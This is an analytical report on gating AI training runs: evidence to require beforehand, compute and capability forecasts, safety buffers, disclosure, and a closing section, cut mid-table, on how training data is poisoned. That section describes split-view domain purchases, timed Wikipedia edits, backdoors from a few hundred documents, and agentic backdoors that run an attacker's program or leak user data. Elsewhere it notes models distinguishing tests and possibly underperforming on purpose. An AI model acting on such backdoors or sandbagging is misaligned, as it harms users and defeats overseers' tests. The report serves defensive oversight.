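# Stage Gates for AI Model Training and the Verification of Training Supply Chains

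## What a stage gate is and what an AI training run depends on

A stage gate is a point in a project where work continues only if required evidence meets criteria fixed in advance. NASA began to run space projects this way in the 1960s, and companies later adopted the method to develop many kinds of new products.

In AI, the costly step to put behind a gate is the training run, the computation that sets a model's behaviour from data. A leading developer's run can occupy tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months. It also depends on datasets, code, hardware and older models that the developer often did not make and may never have inspected. Anyone who wants to put a gate before such a run has to decide what evidence would justify proceeding and how an outsider could check it.

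### Evidence, criteria and decision

Robert Cooper's *The Stage-Gate Model* divides a gate into deliverables, criteria and outputs. The project team submits deliverables that the company specified in advance, such as test results or a financial analysis. Senior managers judge these against criteria for whether the work is ready for the next stage and whether that stage is worth paying for. They then choose one of four outputs: go, kill, hold, or recycle, which sends the team back to redo work. A gate differs from a progress meeting because a go decision also sets the budget, the staff and the date of the next gate.

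Cooper, a management researcher, first used the term in print in 1988, but the practice is older. *The changing context of innovation management*, by Trott, Baxter and colleagues, traces the first generation to NASA's scheme for working with contractors, which put a review at the end of each phase and dealt mainly with engineering. US defence procurement has comparable milestone reviews. Under NASA's (2024) space flight directive, one named official decides at each "Key Decision Point" whether and how a project proceeds. The responsible parties then sign a memorandum that records the limits on the project and how far its managers may change plans without new approval. NASA Goddard's *7120.5D*, a digest of an earlier edition of these rules, traces the decision points to criticism from government auditors and says they are meant to force management to make a conscious decision.

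For an AI project, the useful decisions are go, go with conditions, hold, and stop. Chapter 3 of a NASA handbook, on the project life cycle, allows approvals with "liens" that the project must clear by an agreed date. Without a deadline and someone who can halt the work if it is missed, a conditional go has the same effect as an unconditional one.

A gate criterion is a testable condition with a threshold and a named method of measurement. "Fewer than one in 10,000 sampled files fails a named malware scan" is a gate criterion, but "the data is clean" is not, because it has no threshold or method. *The Moral Check* (2026) proposes four gates for AI on this pattern. The first is a yes-or-no decision on the project's purpose, made before the developer allocates any chips. The next two have a pass mark of 75 out of 100. The last requires a composite score of 80, and any critical breach reduces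 that score to zero, so good marks elsewhere cannot offset it. A mark of 75 means little until someone has shown that models scoring 75 behave better than models scoring 65.

*Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) implements the gate as software. A program submits a bundle of measurements and receives a signed decision to pass, block or throttle. The decision includes reasons, each with its value, threshold and rule. A failure automatically blocks the next step.

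Company practice is looser. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy, under which a leadership team asks for more testing, requires further safeguards or approves the model for release. The policy also commits the company to stop development if a model reaches a critical risk threshold and no safeguard can reduce the risk. The assessors scored these go/no-go rules at 75% and wanted more detail on who makes the decisions and when.

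### How developers make a model, and where gates can stand

A general-purpose AI model is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on numbers called weights. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the model's mistakes. During training, engineers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, which they can test or use to restart training after a fault.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, divides AI development into stages that overlap in practice. In the first stage, data collection, developers gather material from across the internet, remove duplicates and harmful content, and put the rest into a standard format. A gate can come at the end of this stage, when the dataset is final and the expensive chips are not yet in use.

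In pretraining, the model then processes billions or trillions of examples and becomes a "base model" with broad but unrefined abilities. This stage can also include gates at checkpoints. A trigger point is a milestone, such as a set amount of computation, that requires a further evaluation.

Fine-tuning trains the base model further, on narrower data or with rewards for good answers. Developers usually alternate between fine-tuning and testing until the results satisfy them, so evaluation is more a repeated activity than a separate stage. There can be one gate before fine-tuning, when reviewers can test the base model, and another before release. A developer that uses its own models internally also needs a gate before that use, since outsiders know little about it. If the developer plans to publish the weights, the gate before publication is the last effective one, because nobody can recall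 published weights.

Developers continue to fine-tune models after release as they update their products. Each fine-tuning run is a separate training run with its own data, and it can change behaviour approved at an earlier gate.

The usual measure of a run's size is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it performs, in units called FLOP (floating-point operations). Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert operations into money as follows:

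cost = FLOP ÷ (peak operations per second of one chip × share of the peak achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 112 million chip-hours on chips that have a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second and work at 25% of that peak. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $225 million. With 100,000 chips, it lasts just under seven weeks. The largest run known to Epoch AI, a research group, by mid-2026 was for the model Grok 4 and was about five times that size. Epoch AI also finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and the cost of training them about 3.5-fold a year.

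### Early gates rest on forecasts

Cooper compares staged investment to five-card stud poker, where the bets grow as more cards turn face up. AI training differs in that the most informative evidence, the behaviour of the finished model, arrives only after the developer has paid for the run. Reviewers at a gate before pretraining have no model to test, so they must rely on forecasts of its capabilities and on the inputs to the run. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which suggests that regulators could come to require a risk assessment before the largest runs, lists evidence of this kind: expected capabilities and risks, details of information security, and plans for testing.

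Denain and Wu estimate that the final runs behind released models took only 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, or roughly $500 million out of $5 billion. For two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, they put the share at 12.3% and 22.6%. The rest went on experiments, generating artificial training data and models that the companies never released. The estimates cover only three companies and have wide error bars. The sums are also out of date. According to figures in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. If the proportions still hold, a gate before the final run controls a small part of the research budget, and the earlier experiments go unreviewed unless they have their own gate.

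Those experiments do give reviewers something to examine. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, who calls the experiments essential before a company commits to a long pretraining run. But companies run them to learn whether a training recipe is worth scaling up, not whether the resulting model will be safe, and a small model may lack the abilities that would make the large one dangerous.

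Waiting until the model is finished does not remove the uncertainty either. The *International AI Safety Report* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that results on tests before release do not reliably predict how a system performs, or what risk it poses, in real use. It has also become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. Evidence from the finished model is still better than earlier evidence, but it is available only after the training run is complete.

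### False passes and needless stops

Reviewers at any gate can make two kinds of error. A false pass lets through a run or model that they should have stopped, and a needless stop halts one that was fine. A stricter threshold leads to fewer false passes but more needless stops, and only better evidence reduces both.

Reviewers should stop a run when the expected loss from passing it exceeds the expected loss from stopping it. Let *p* be the probability, given the evidence, that the run is a bad one, *H* the loss from a false pass and *C* the loss from a needless stop. The rule is then to stop when *pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently when *p* > *C*/(*C* + *H*). If a false pass would be 99 times as bad as a needless stop, reviewers should stop at any probability above 1%. A hold makes sense when a further test could change the decision and the loss from the delay is smaller than the loss from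 the mistake it might prevent.

Nobody has a firm figure for *H* for a frontier model, but the formula still shows why a project needs different thresholds at different gates. An early false pass may waste only the money spent before a later gate catches the fault. Later tests are likely to miss some faults, however, possibly including tampered training data, so the early check on data should have a strict threshold even though many gates follow it.

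A false pass can come to light through an accident, but a needless stop is harder to detect because there is no finished model to check the decision against. Trott and colleagues cite research on product development in which firms gave the early phases of a project too few resources. This made the project look worse than it was, and strict gates could then end it. In Cooper's setting, both mistakes mostly hurt the firm itself. In AI training, a needless stop mostly hurts the developer, while much of the harm from a false pass may fall on other people. A developer that judges its own runs therefore has a reason to be lenient.

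### The six components of the training supply chain

Early gates depend heavily on inputs. Guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) lists six components that together form the training supply chain. The centre updated the guidance in March 2026, jointly with agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

| Component | Example | What a compromise could do |
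|---|---|---|
| Training data | A dataset from an outside provider | Altered examples (data poisoning) could degrade the model or make it respond maliciously to one particular feature of an input |
| Models | A pretrained model from a public sharing site | Malicious code in the file could run as soon as an engineer loads it |
| Software | A published AI library | An attacker could steal access tokens or take control of a machine; in 2024 users of one compromised library unknowingly installed cryptocurrency-mining malware |
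| Infrastructure | The network used to administer a computing cluster | An intruder could copy the training data or interfere with the run |
| Hardware | The firmware of an AI chip | Tampered firmware could give an attacker a foothold that ordinary security software does not see |
| Third-party services | A cloud company that stores the data | A breach at the provider, or through another customer on shared machines, could expose the data or open a way into the developer's systems |

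NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), a summary of the same guidance, lists five components because it counts infrastructure and hardware as one. The agencies consider most infrastructure and hardware risks to be the same as in ordinary computing, with some extra exposure through the drivers and firmware of AI chips. The guidance also covers data that is inaccurate or unrepresentative without any attacker's involvement.

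The six components overlap, because a pretrained model has its own supply chain of data, software and chips that somebody else chose. A developer who fine-tunes a downloaded model inherits those choices but usually sees only the weights.

### Checking a record and checking the thing recorded

Reviewers at a gate rarely examine these components directly. They usually read records, such as a supplier's documentation, logs and checksums. A checksum is a short value computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. The Australian Cyber Security Centre cautions that checksums and digital signatures verify data only against its source, and do not cover changes made before publication. If a dataset already contains poisoned examples when its publisher computes the checksum, every customer's copy will contain those examples and still match the checksum.

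Verifying a record establishes that it is authentic and unaltered. Someone still has to examine the data, test the weights or inspect the chip to verify what the record describes. Checking the record is easier and still useful because a mismatch is a good reason to stop, although a match doesn't show that the file was any good. The automated gate in *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* has the same limit. Its signed manifest identifies the file behind each decision and who signed for it, but the signature can be valid even if the test was badly designed.

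*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) makes the same distinction for auditors. Auditors without operational and technical information can judge how a company designed its controls, but not how well the controls work. To judge that, they need technical material such as weights, system logs and evaluation results, which is also the material whose leak would harm the company most. The paper recommends secure rooms and monitored, time-limited sessions as a compromise. OpenAI has tried a version of this by giving the testing organisation Apollo Research limited access to the internal reasoning traces of two models, o3 and o4-mini, so that Apollo could check them for signs of scheming.

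## The evidence to require before a training run starts

At the gate before a large training run, the development team can give reviewers a file with eight parts: a statement of purpose with a risk assessment, a compute estimate, a capability forecast, evaluations of the predecessor model, results of small trial runs, documentation of the data, evidence of security readiness, and an evaluation plan with pass marks and stopping rules. Each part covers a different issue, and none can replace a test of the finished model.

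### Purpose and risk assessment

The team first sets out what the model is for, who will use it and what harm it might cause. This is fairly simple for a system with one job. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Australian Government AI technical standard* (2025) requires government agencies to analyse harms at the design stage and work out which errors matter more, for instance whether it is worse to miss a cyberattack or to flag a legitimate user as a threat.

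A general-purpose model has no single job, so developers work from threat scenarios. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, a template from a non-profit that evaluates AI models, defines unacceptable risks, including a model that makes non-experts significantly more likely to succeed with chemical or biological weapons that could kill more than 100 people. Testers can look for an ability defined this precisely, but the list of scenarios may still be incomplete. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) asked evaluators for a compelling case that they had left out no substantial threat, which is hard to make because they cannot test for a scenario nobody has thought of.

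### The compute estimate

A dense model uses all its parameters (its weights) on every piece of text. For such a model, the usual estimate of pretraining compute is:

C ≈ 6ND

*C* is the number of arithmetic operations, *N* the number of parameters, and *D* the number of tokens, or word fragments, that the model processes in training. Making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens therefore needs:

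6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations

The run passes 10²⁵ operations, the level that triggers a notification duty in the European Union, after about 4.2 trillion tokens, or 28% of its total. With 100,000 of the chips in the earlier cost example, also running at 25% of their peak, the run takes about 17 days and costs about $80 million. It passes 10²⁵ operations on the fifth day.

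The team can use the same arithmetic to place evaluation milestones. Anthropic's 2024 policy required a full assessment once a model had at least four times the "effective compute" of the last fully assessed model. Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra operations. If the last assessed model used 4 × 10²⁴ operations, the new run reaches four times that figure, 1.6 × 10²⁵, after 44% of its tokens. If the new training recipe needs only half the compute for the same result, the milestone comes earlier, at 8 × 10²⁴ operations, or 22% of the tokens. The file should therefore state the team's estimate of its algorithmic gains as well as the raw operation count.

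Testing also takes time. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, estimates that testers can finish automated comparisons within days, but that a closer assessment of a model near a danger threshold can take a couple of weeks. A two-week assessment of a checkpoint from the fifth day would end after the training run, so the plan has to specify whether the chips stop during the assessment. The checkpoint may also need some fine-tuning before its benchmark scores are informative.

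Reviewers can check the estimate against the number of chips, the dates and the size of the dataset. They should also ask what it leaves out, since the formula does not count the extra compute needed to process long texts or any reinforcement learning (training by reward) after pretraining. For a model that activates only some of its parameters on each token, *N* should count only the active ones.

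Even a correct estimate of the run's size does not measure the model's abilities. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites research that found large differences in ability among models with similar training compute, depending on what developers did after pretraining.

### Small trial runs and forecasts of loss

Developers forecast a large model's performance by training a series of small ones and fitting a formula called a scaling law. The standard version predicts loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token in text it has not seen:

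L(N, D) = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

*E* is the loss that would remain however large the model and dataset became. The team estimates the constants *E*, *A*, *B*, α and β from the small runs, then substitutes the planned run's *N* and *D*.

In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested how small those runs can be. They fitted scaling laws to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested the laws on a model with 268 million. The results depended mostly on how many combinations of training settings they tried at each size. With 16 combinations they could not estimate the law reliably, and the estimate was accurate only with 256. A file that reports a scaling law should therefore record how thoroughly the team tuned the small models.

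Such a search is practical because small runs take little compute. If data grows in proportion to parameters, one run at a billion parameters takes as much compute as 1,024 runs at 34 million.

Extrapolating much further is riskier. Lourie and colleagues repeated the fit on independent samples of runs, and the fitted laws agreed near the data but diverged at larger sizes, mainly because the estimates of *E* varied widely. The 400-billion-parameter model in the example is about 1,500 times the size of their largest test model. Leading developers can run much larger trials, which shortens the extrapolation but doesn't remove it.

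Trial runs are also weaker evidence about new data than about a new design. Models trained on the same data to the same pretraining loss tend to have the same capabilities. This doesn't hold when the data changes, and Lourie and colleagues consider small experiments of limited use in that case. A developer that plans to add a large collection of biology papers, for example, can't rely on the loss to show what the model will learn from them.

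### Forecasts of specific capabilities

Loss is an average over all kinds of text, but a gate may depend on one ability. Lourie and colleagues cite an earlier study in which as few as 39% of tasks improved predictably with scale.

More recent methods have smaller errors. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) trained a neural network on the checkpoints of published models to predict how accuracy develops. The network's mean error across 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a conventional formula. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) fits benchmark scores directly to training compute, using 130 experiments and twelve benchmarks. Its largest models had 17 billion parameters and were trained on 350 billion tokens. By the 6ND rule, that took about 3.6 × 10²² operations, a thousandth of the example run's compute.

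An average error of 2% is good enough for planning a budget but less reassuring at a safety gate, because the average can hide a large error on the one task that matters. Hu and colleagues note that performance on some tasks plateaus or even gets worse with scale. The forecasts are also for benchmark scores, and METR warns in its draft that scores on the cyber and biology benchmarks it lists do not map clearly to real-world harm.

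Reinforcement learning after pretraining adds a further source of error. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed common limits, based on pretraining loss and other measures, that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour to an agreed standard. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that loss has an advantage over raw compute because it also reflects better algorithms.

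Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that loss helps forecast a model's strength after pretraining but has drawbacks as a limit. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904. On Anthropic's capability index, which combines many benchmarks, they score 127 and 142.5, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than either, about 0.876, but scores lower than o1, at 137, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). On a similar index maintained by Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in late 2024. The gap between GPT-4o and o1 is therefore worth about a year of progress, and a forecast of pretraining loss would have missed it.

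The index's trend can also change. Epoch AI dates a 90% acceleration to April 2024, so a forecast that extended the earlier trend would have been too low. A capability forecast should give a range, with a separate estimate for gains made after pretraining. In 2024 Anthropic had no measure for those gains and instead required a new assessment after six months of accumulated improvements.

### Evaluations of the predecessor model

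The predecessor is usually the closest thing to the planned model that reviewers can test. The Frontier Model Forum describes three kinds of assessment, which differ in cost and realism:

- A relative assessment compares benchmark scores with those of a model that the developer has already judged safe.
- A bottleneck assessment tests for a skill that an attacker would need and usually lacks, such as the laboratory skill to make a biological weapon.
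- A threat simulation has people attempt a safe version of the whole task, some with the model and some without.

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* adds a standard for negative results. Testers should choose tasks that any dangerous model could do and make a serious effort to get the model to do them, including by fine-tuning it and giving it tools. They can count the ability as absent only if the model still fails.

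Good test results show how far the predecessor is from a threshold, but the new model may cross it in a single training run. The results can also be wrong about the predecessor itself, because experts may have picked the wrong bottleneck to test or attackers may combine two models with different strengths. Reviewers should ask for the testing methods as well as the scores. When Anthropic reviewed its own tests in 2024, it found that some lacked basic techniques such as asking the model to reason step by step.

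### Data documentation and security readiness

The data section of the file records where the data came from, what it contains, what consent or licence covers it and how the team changed it. The Australian standard requires agencies to record most of this and to keep training data separate from test data, since a model that has seen the test questions will score higher than it should. Documentation can also alert reviewers to particular risks. For example, the Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers exempt models below a set amount of compute from assessment, but may still assess one trained mainly on biological sequences. Reviewers also need checks on the data itself, because the documents can't show that nobody has tampered with it.

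Security has to be ready before the run because a thief can copy a checkpoint long before release. METR's draft framework uses a five-level security scale from RAND, a research organisation. It requires level 3, which should stop most criminals and insiders, before a developer builds a model with dangerous cyber or weapons abilities. For a model that could automate much of AI research, it requires at least level 4, which is meant to withstand standard operations by the leading state hackers. METR admits that level 4 measures "have not yet been developed", so a developer that adopts this criterion has to either hold off training such a model or waive its own rule.

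Audits and simulated break-ins can show that controls exist and withstand the attacks the testers tried, but they provide little evidence about how the controls would hold up against a better-funded attacker. METR's template for developers behind the frontier sets a deadline for resolving doubts about security. Under the template, a company halts frontier development if it cannot confirm within four weeks of starting an assessment that its security matches the model's abilities.

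### The evaluation plan and the safety buffer

The plan lists the tests, the checkpoints at which they will run, who will run them and the scores at which training will stop. It should also specify how much effort testers will put into drawing out the model's abilities, since almost any model looks safe in a quick test.

A pass mark has to sit below the level of real danger, because the model keeps improving until the next test. Let *T* be the score at which the model becomes dangerous, *g* the largest plausible gain before the next test and *e* the measurement error. The team should stop or pause the run when the score *s* satisfies:

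s > T − g − e

If *T* is 38%, *g* is 8 points and *e* is 3 points, the run stops if the score is above 27%. METR's template gives 38.4% as the average expert's score on BioLP-Bench, a test of biology laboratory protocols, so a danger level near 38% is plausible for that test. But a model could match experts on the benchmark and still be unable to help anyone build a weapon, or it could be dangerous at a lower score.

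*g* is the hardest number to defend because capabilities are hard to forecast. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, required tests to give warning early enough that a model with six times the effective compute would still be below the danger level. In October 2024, the company admitted that its evaluations in one domain had not been designed to establish this sixfold buffer (Anthropic, 2026). It could not make confident predictions with its techniques, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. It judged the risk minimal because capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly, but added that quantitative predictions might become necessary.

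Researchers have since become better at predicting benchmark scores, as Hu and colleagues' results show, but none of the forecasting studies above predicts when a model will cross a danger threshold. Judging finished models has also become harder. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. The company concluded that the model had not crossed it, but called the necessary assessments more subjective than it would like. Anthropic's current policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), relies on regular risk reports.

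Without a reliable *g*, the practical substitute is to test more often, so that less can change between tests. The Frontier Model Forum recommends running automated tests that need few resources during training as "leading indicators", and taking a closer look if scores jump. An unexpectedly low score can also justify a closer look, because the test may be faulty or the model may be underperforming on purpose.

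### Published criteria compared

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a safety engineering method by Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York (2021), divides development into six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data management, model learning, verification and deployment. At each stage the team makes a safety claim, such as that the data is complete enough for the conditions in which the system will operate, and writes an argument that links the claim to named evidence. Missing evidence then shows up as a gap in the argument. The method starts from a defined system in a defined environment, such as a vehicle that has to detect pedestrians, so it is much harder to apply to a model that people can use for almost anything.

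SP 800-218A (2024), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), extends an existing set of secure software practices to generative AI. Among other things, it recommends that developers protect the weights and confirm the integrity of data before training on it. It covers the security and data parts of an evidence file but not the forecast of capabilities.

| Document | What the developer prepares | Numbers it supplies | If the evidence falls short |
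|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Transformation Agency | Success criteria, limits on training, secure infrastructure | None; each agency sets its own | Refine the model, replace it, change the requirements or retire it |
| METR | A safety case before each scale-up, approved by a committee and a third party | Reassess at four times the effective compute or after six months; benchmark pass marks left blank | Add safeguards or halt |
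| Frontier Model Forum | A screening of planned runs, then one or more of the three assessments | Typical testing times, but no pass marks | Test further or add safeguards |
| AMLAS | An argument with evidence for each stage | None; the team derives them from the system's safety requirements | Return to an earlier stage |
| NIST SP 800-218A | Secure development practices for data, code and weights | None | Left to the developer |

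Of the five, METR's template comes closest to a gate before training, because the team may not scale up until someone else has approved its case. Statements 20 to 25 of the Australian standard cover more, from planning a model to validating it, choosing between trained versions and improving them, but much of the text lists topics to consider. The standard only recommends "start small, scale gradually". None of the five gives a pass mark that a reviewer could apply to today's frontier models. General documents probably can't, because benchmarks go out of date quickly. The reference scores in METR's template, for example, come from 2024 models.

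### What developers should disclose

Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, considers how much of this evidence should leave the company. Sixteen companies promised at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024 to assess risks before and during training as appropriate, and to be open about how they do so. Belfield lists eight things that they could disclose before a run:

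- start and end dates
- expected compute
- a description of the data
- expected capabilities and risks
- plans for monitoring during training
- the location, ownership and power source of the computing cluster
- security measures
- the teams that will test the model, with the time and resources they will have

Government testers can use the dates to reserve staff. An outsider can also check whether the dates, compute, dataset size and expected capabilities are consistent with each other, as scaling laws imply they should be. A mismatch would be a reason to ask questions, but a match is weaker evidence because all four figures come from the developer.

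Some items could help competitors or attackers, so Belfield suggests a public version and a more detailed one for the government. For example, a company might state publicly that its security meets its commitments and give the details only to its government. Belfield leaves open how much commercially sensitive information, such as release dates, should be public, and asks companies to weigh each case.

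This list covers one run at a time. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies also report how much of their research AI carries out, how well they oversee their AI agents and how they divide their compute. These reports would cover some of the experiments that come before the final run and use most of the research budget. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators access to internal systems and data, so that the figures don't depend only on its own reporting.

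### Whether the file becomes paperwork

A file like this can become a formality. The team writes the eight required documents, the reviewers check only that they are all there, and the run starts on the planned date. Belfield replies that companies already have the information and that writing it up costs little compared with the run. That addresses the complaint about burden, but not the worry that the file changes nothing.

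Setting thresholds before training starts is a better approach. A company that has spent $40 million on a half-finished model will find reasons to read an ambiguous score as safe, but it has less room to do so if it has already written down which score would stop the run. The Frontier Model Forum makes a similar case for preregistration, in which testers record their methods and scoring rules before they begin so that they cannot adjust them to suit the results.

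Anthropic's experience supports both sides. Its policy specified a sixfold buffer, so the company had to disclose that it had not demonstrated one. The same review found that evaluations had finished three days after a three-month deadline. Anthropic said the delay had improved the tests, and doubled the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. The change may well have been sensible, but Anthropic was rewriting requirements it had missed. *Train*, the Digital Transformation Agency's overview of statements 20 to 25, similarly allows an agency to update the business requirements if a model keeps missing its criteria.

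Fixed thresholds therefore constrain a team only as much as the rules for changing them do. METR's template requires a committee to approve any change at least two weeks before it takes effect, and requires the company to publish the change. A stricter rule would be reasonable for a single run, allowing the team to tighten a threshold but not loosen it from the first day of training until the decision.

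Even a firm pass mark can measure the wrong thing, or developers may train towards it. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 26* requires agencies to keep test data separate from development data and to give testers some independence from developers. Before the run starts, reviewers can also ask the team which result in each document would have led it to change or cancel the run. If the team cannot name one, that document has no bearing on the decision to start.

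## Checking training data for poisoning and tampering

Data poisoning is the deliberate insertion or alteration of training data. It can make a model perform worse overall or plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. A backdoored model can pass ordinary tests, so it makes sense to check the data for poison before training, when it is still easy to remove.

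A matching checksum does not show whether the data was sound at the source, and no existing method can reliably determine this for a dataset taken from the web.

### How bad data gets in

Some large image datasets are lists of web addresses rather than collections of files. When a domain on the list expires, anyone can buy it and change what the address returns. Developers who download the dataset after the change train on content its curators never saw. This attack is known as split-view poisoning. In May 2025, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and agencies from the United States, the United Kingdom and New Zealand published guidance on AI data security. According to the guidance, buying enough domains for effective poisoning costs roughly $1,000 in many cases, and as little as $60 for one dataset, COYO-700M.

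Wikipedia publishes copies of its text twice a month at known times, so an attacker can time a malicious edit to be copied into the published snapshot before anyone reverts it. The agencies cite an analysis in which attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way.

Attackers can also add text to pages they don't own, through public comments. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, simulated this on 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers train on. They found comments on 3.4% of the pages. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the comments, and 5.5% of the remaining pages survived the quality filters:

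0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

That share is small, but all of Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the dataset whose filters the estimate reuses. The estimate treats every page with comments as open to the attacker, so accounting for moderation and login requirements would lower it. Online advertisements were not a viable route for poisoning because their content doesn't appear in the text that crawlers extract.

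Some website owners deliberately poison the data that AI crawlers collect. In *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, Landymore (2026) reported on a project that gives site owners faulty training data to serve to these crawlers, with the stated aim of damaging AI systems. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that Common Crawl had stored some of this output, along with pages from two "tarpits", which trap crawlers in endless generated text. The three sources contributed 564 distinct documents to Common Crawl in the first half of 2026. One tarpit page from 2025 had also reached FineWeb, a published pretraining dataset.

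Fine-tuning data often comes from contractors, vendors or users, any of whom could be an attacker. An attacker may want to steal other contributors' data rather than sabotage the model. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) reports an experiment in which 50 poisoned examples in a set of about 5,000 made a model leak more of other people's contributions. The share of those contributors' questions that an outsider could extract almost word for word rose from 2.4% to 8.8%.

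Synthetic data, which another model has written or rewritten, can carry over faults from that model or from its source text. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed gibberish and other unnatural poison but preserved about two-thirds of planted false claims. This is unsurprising, since a good rewrite keeps the meaning of the original. Recordings of AI agents at work are also machine-made data, and they can be attacked in a different way.

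### How many documents it takes

Researchers used to assume that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., October 2025). They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the data. They also tested the two smaller sizes with half and double that amount of data, and trained three models per configuration, for a total of 72.

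The planted behaviour was to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. The team measured the gibberish by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant noticeably degraded text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but poisoning with 100 documents did not work. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. That model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest one, but the extra data did not protect it.

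Smaller experiments gave similar results. The team planted one backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. Another, planted during fine-tuning, made a model comply with harmful requests. In the fine-tuning tests, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. This undercuts a recommendation in the May 2025 guidance to add clean data until it outnumbers the poisoned examples. Training on clean data after the poisoned data did weaken the language-switching backdoor, but slowly.

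Anthropic limits the finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviours. Souly and colleagues did not show that a backdoor from pretraining survives the fine-tuning that turns a base model into an assistant. They also left open whether more complex behaviour needs more poisoned documents. Their largest model had 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a complex backdoor planted during pretraining would survive later training. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then turned the models into command-line agents using only clean data. The planted behaviour was to run an attacker's program on the user's computer. When the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, the largest agent did this at least once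 in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts, compared with 13.1% for the smallest. Without a trigger, the agents almost never did it. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean one.

However, this attack used far more poisoned documents than the 2025 study. Hu and colleagues give 2,500 documents as 0.0005% of their data, so 0.1% is about 500,000 documents. In a single run with 2,500 poisoned documents and a rare string as the trigger, the 4-billion-parameter agent carried out the attack on only 1.4% of prompts. A backdoor that has to survive further training and produce a working command seems to need many more poisoned documents than one that produces gibberish.

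Evidence about model size also conflicts. Graf and colleagues trained models to favour one company over a competitor, then fine-tuned them on clean data. About 40% of the effect remained in their smallest model, which had 65 million parameters, but less than 15% remained in one with 709 million. Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend: backdoors grew stronger in larger models. Both results may be right, since learning a slight preference is different from learning a triggered command. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) adds that a model's sensitivity to gibberish and language-switching data changes during training as well as with size. A gate should therefore set its criteria in numbers of documents rather than percentages, but the figure of 250 documents comes from one set-up and is not a general safety limit.

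### Poison in recorded agent sessions

Developers often train an agent on recordings of a stronger "teacher" agent as it browses websites or uses software tools. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) studied three ways to attack this process. In each, the attacker tried to make the trained agent send private user data to an outside server when a trigger appeared. The study used two standard tests, τ-Bench for customer-service tool use and WebArena for web browsing.

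| Threat model | What the attacker controls | Poisoned data | Tasks in which the agent leaked data |
|---|---|---|---|
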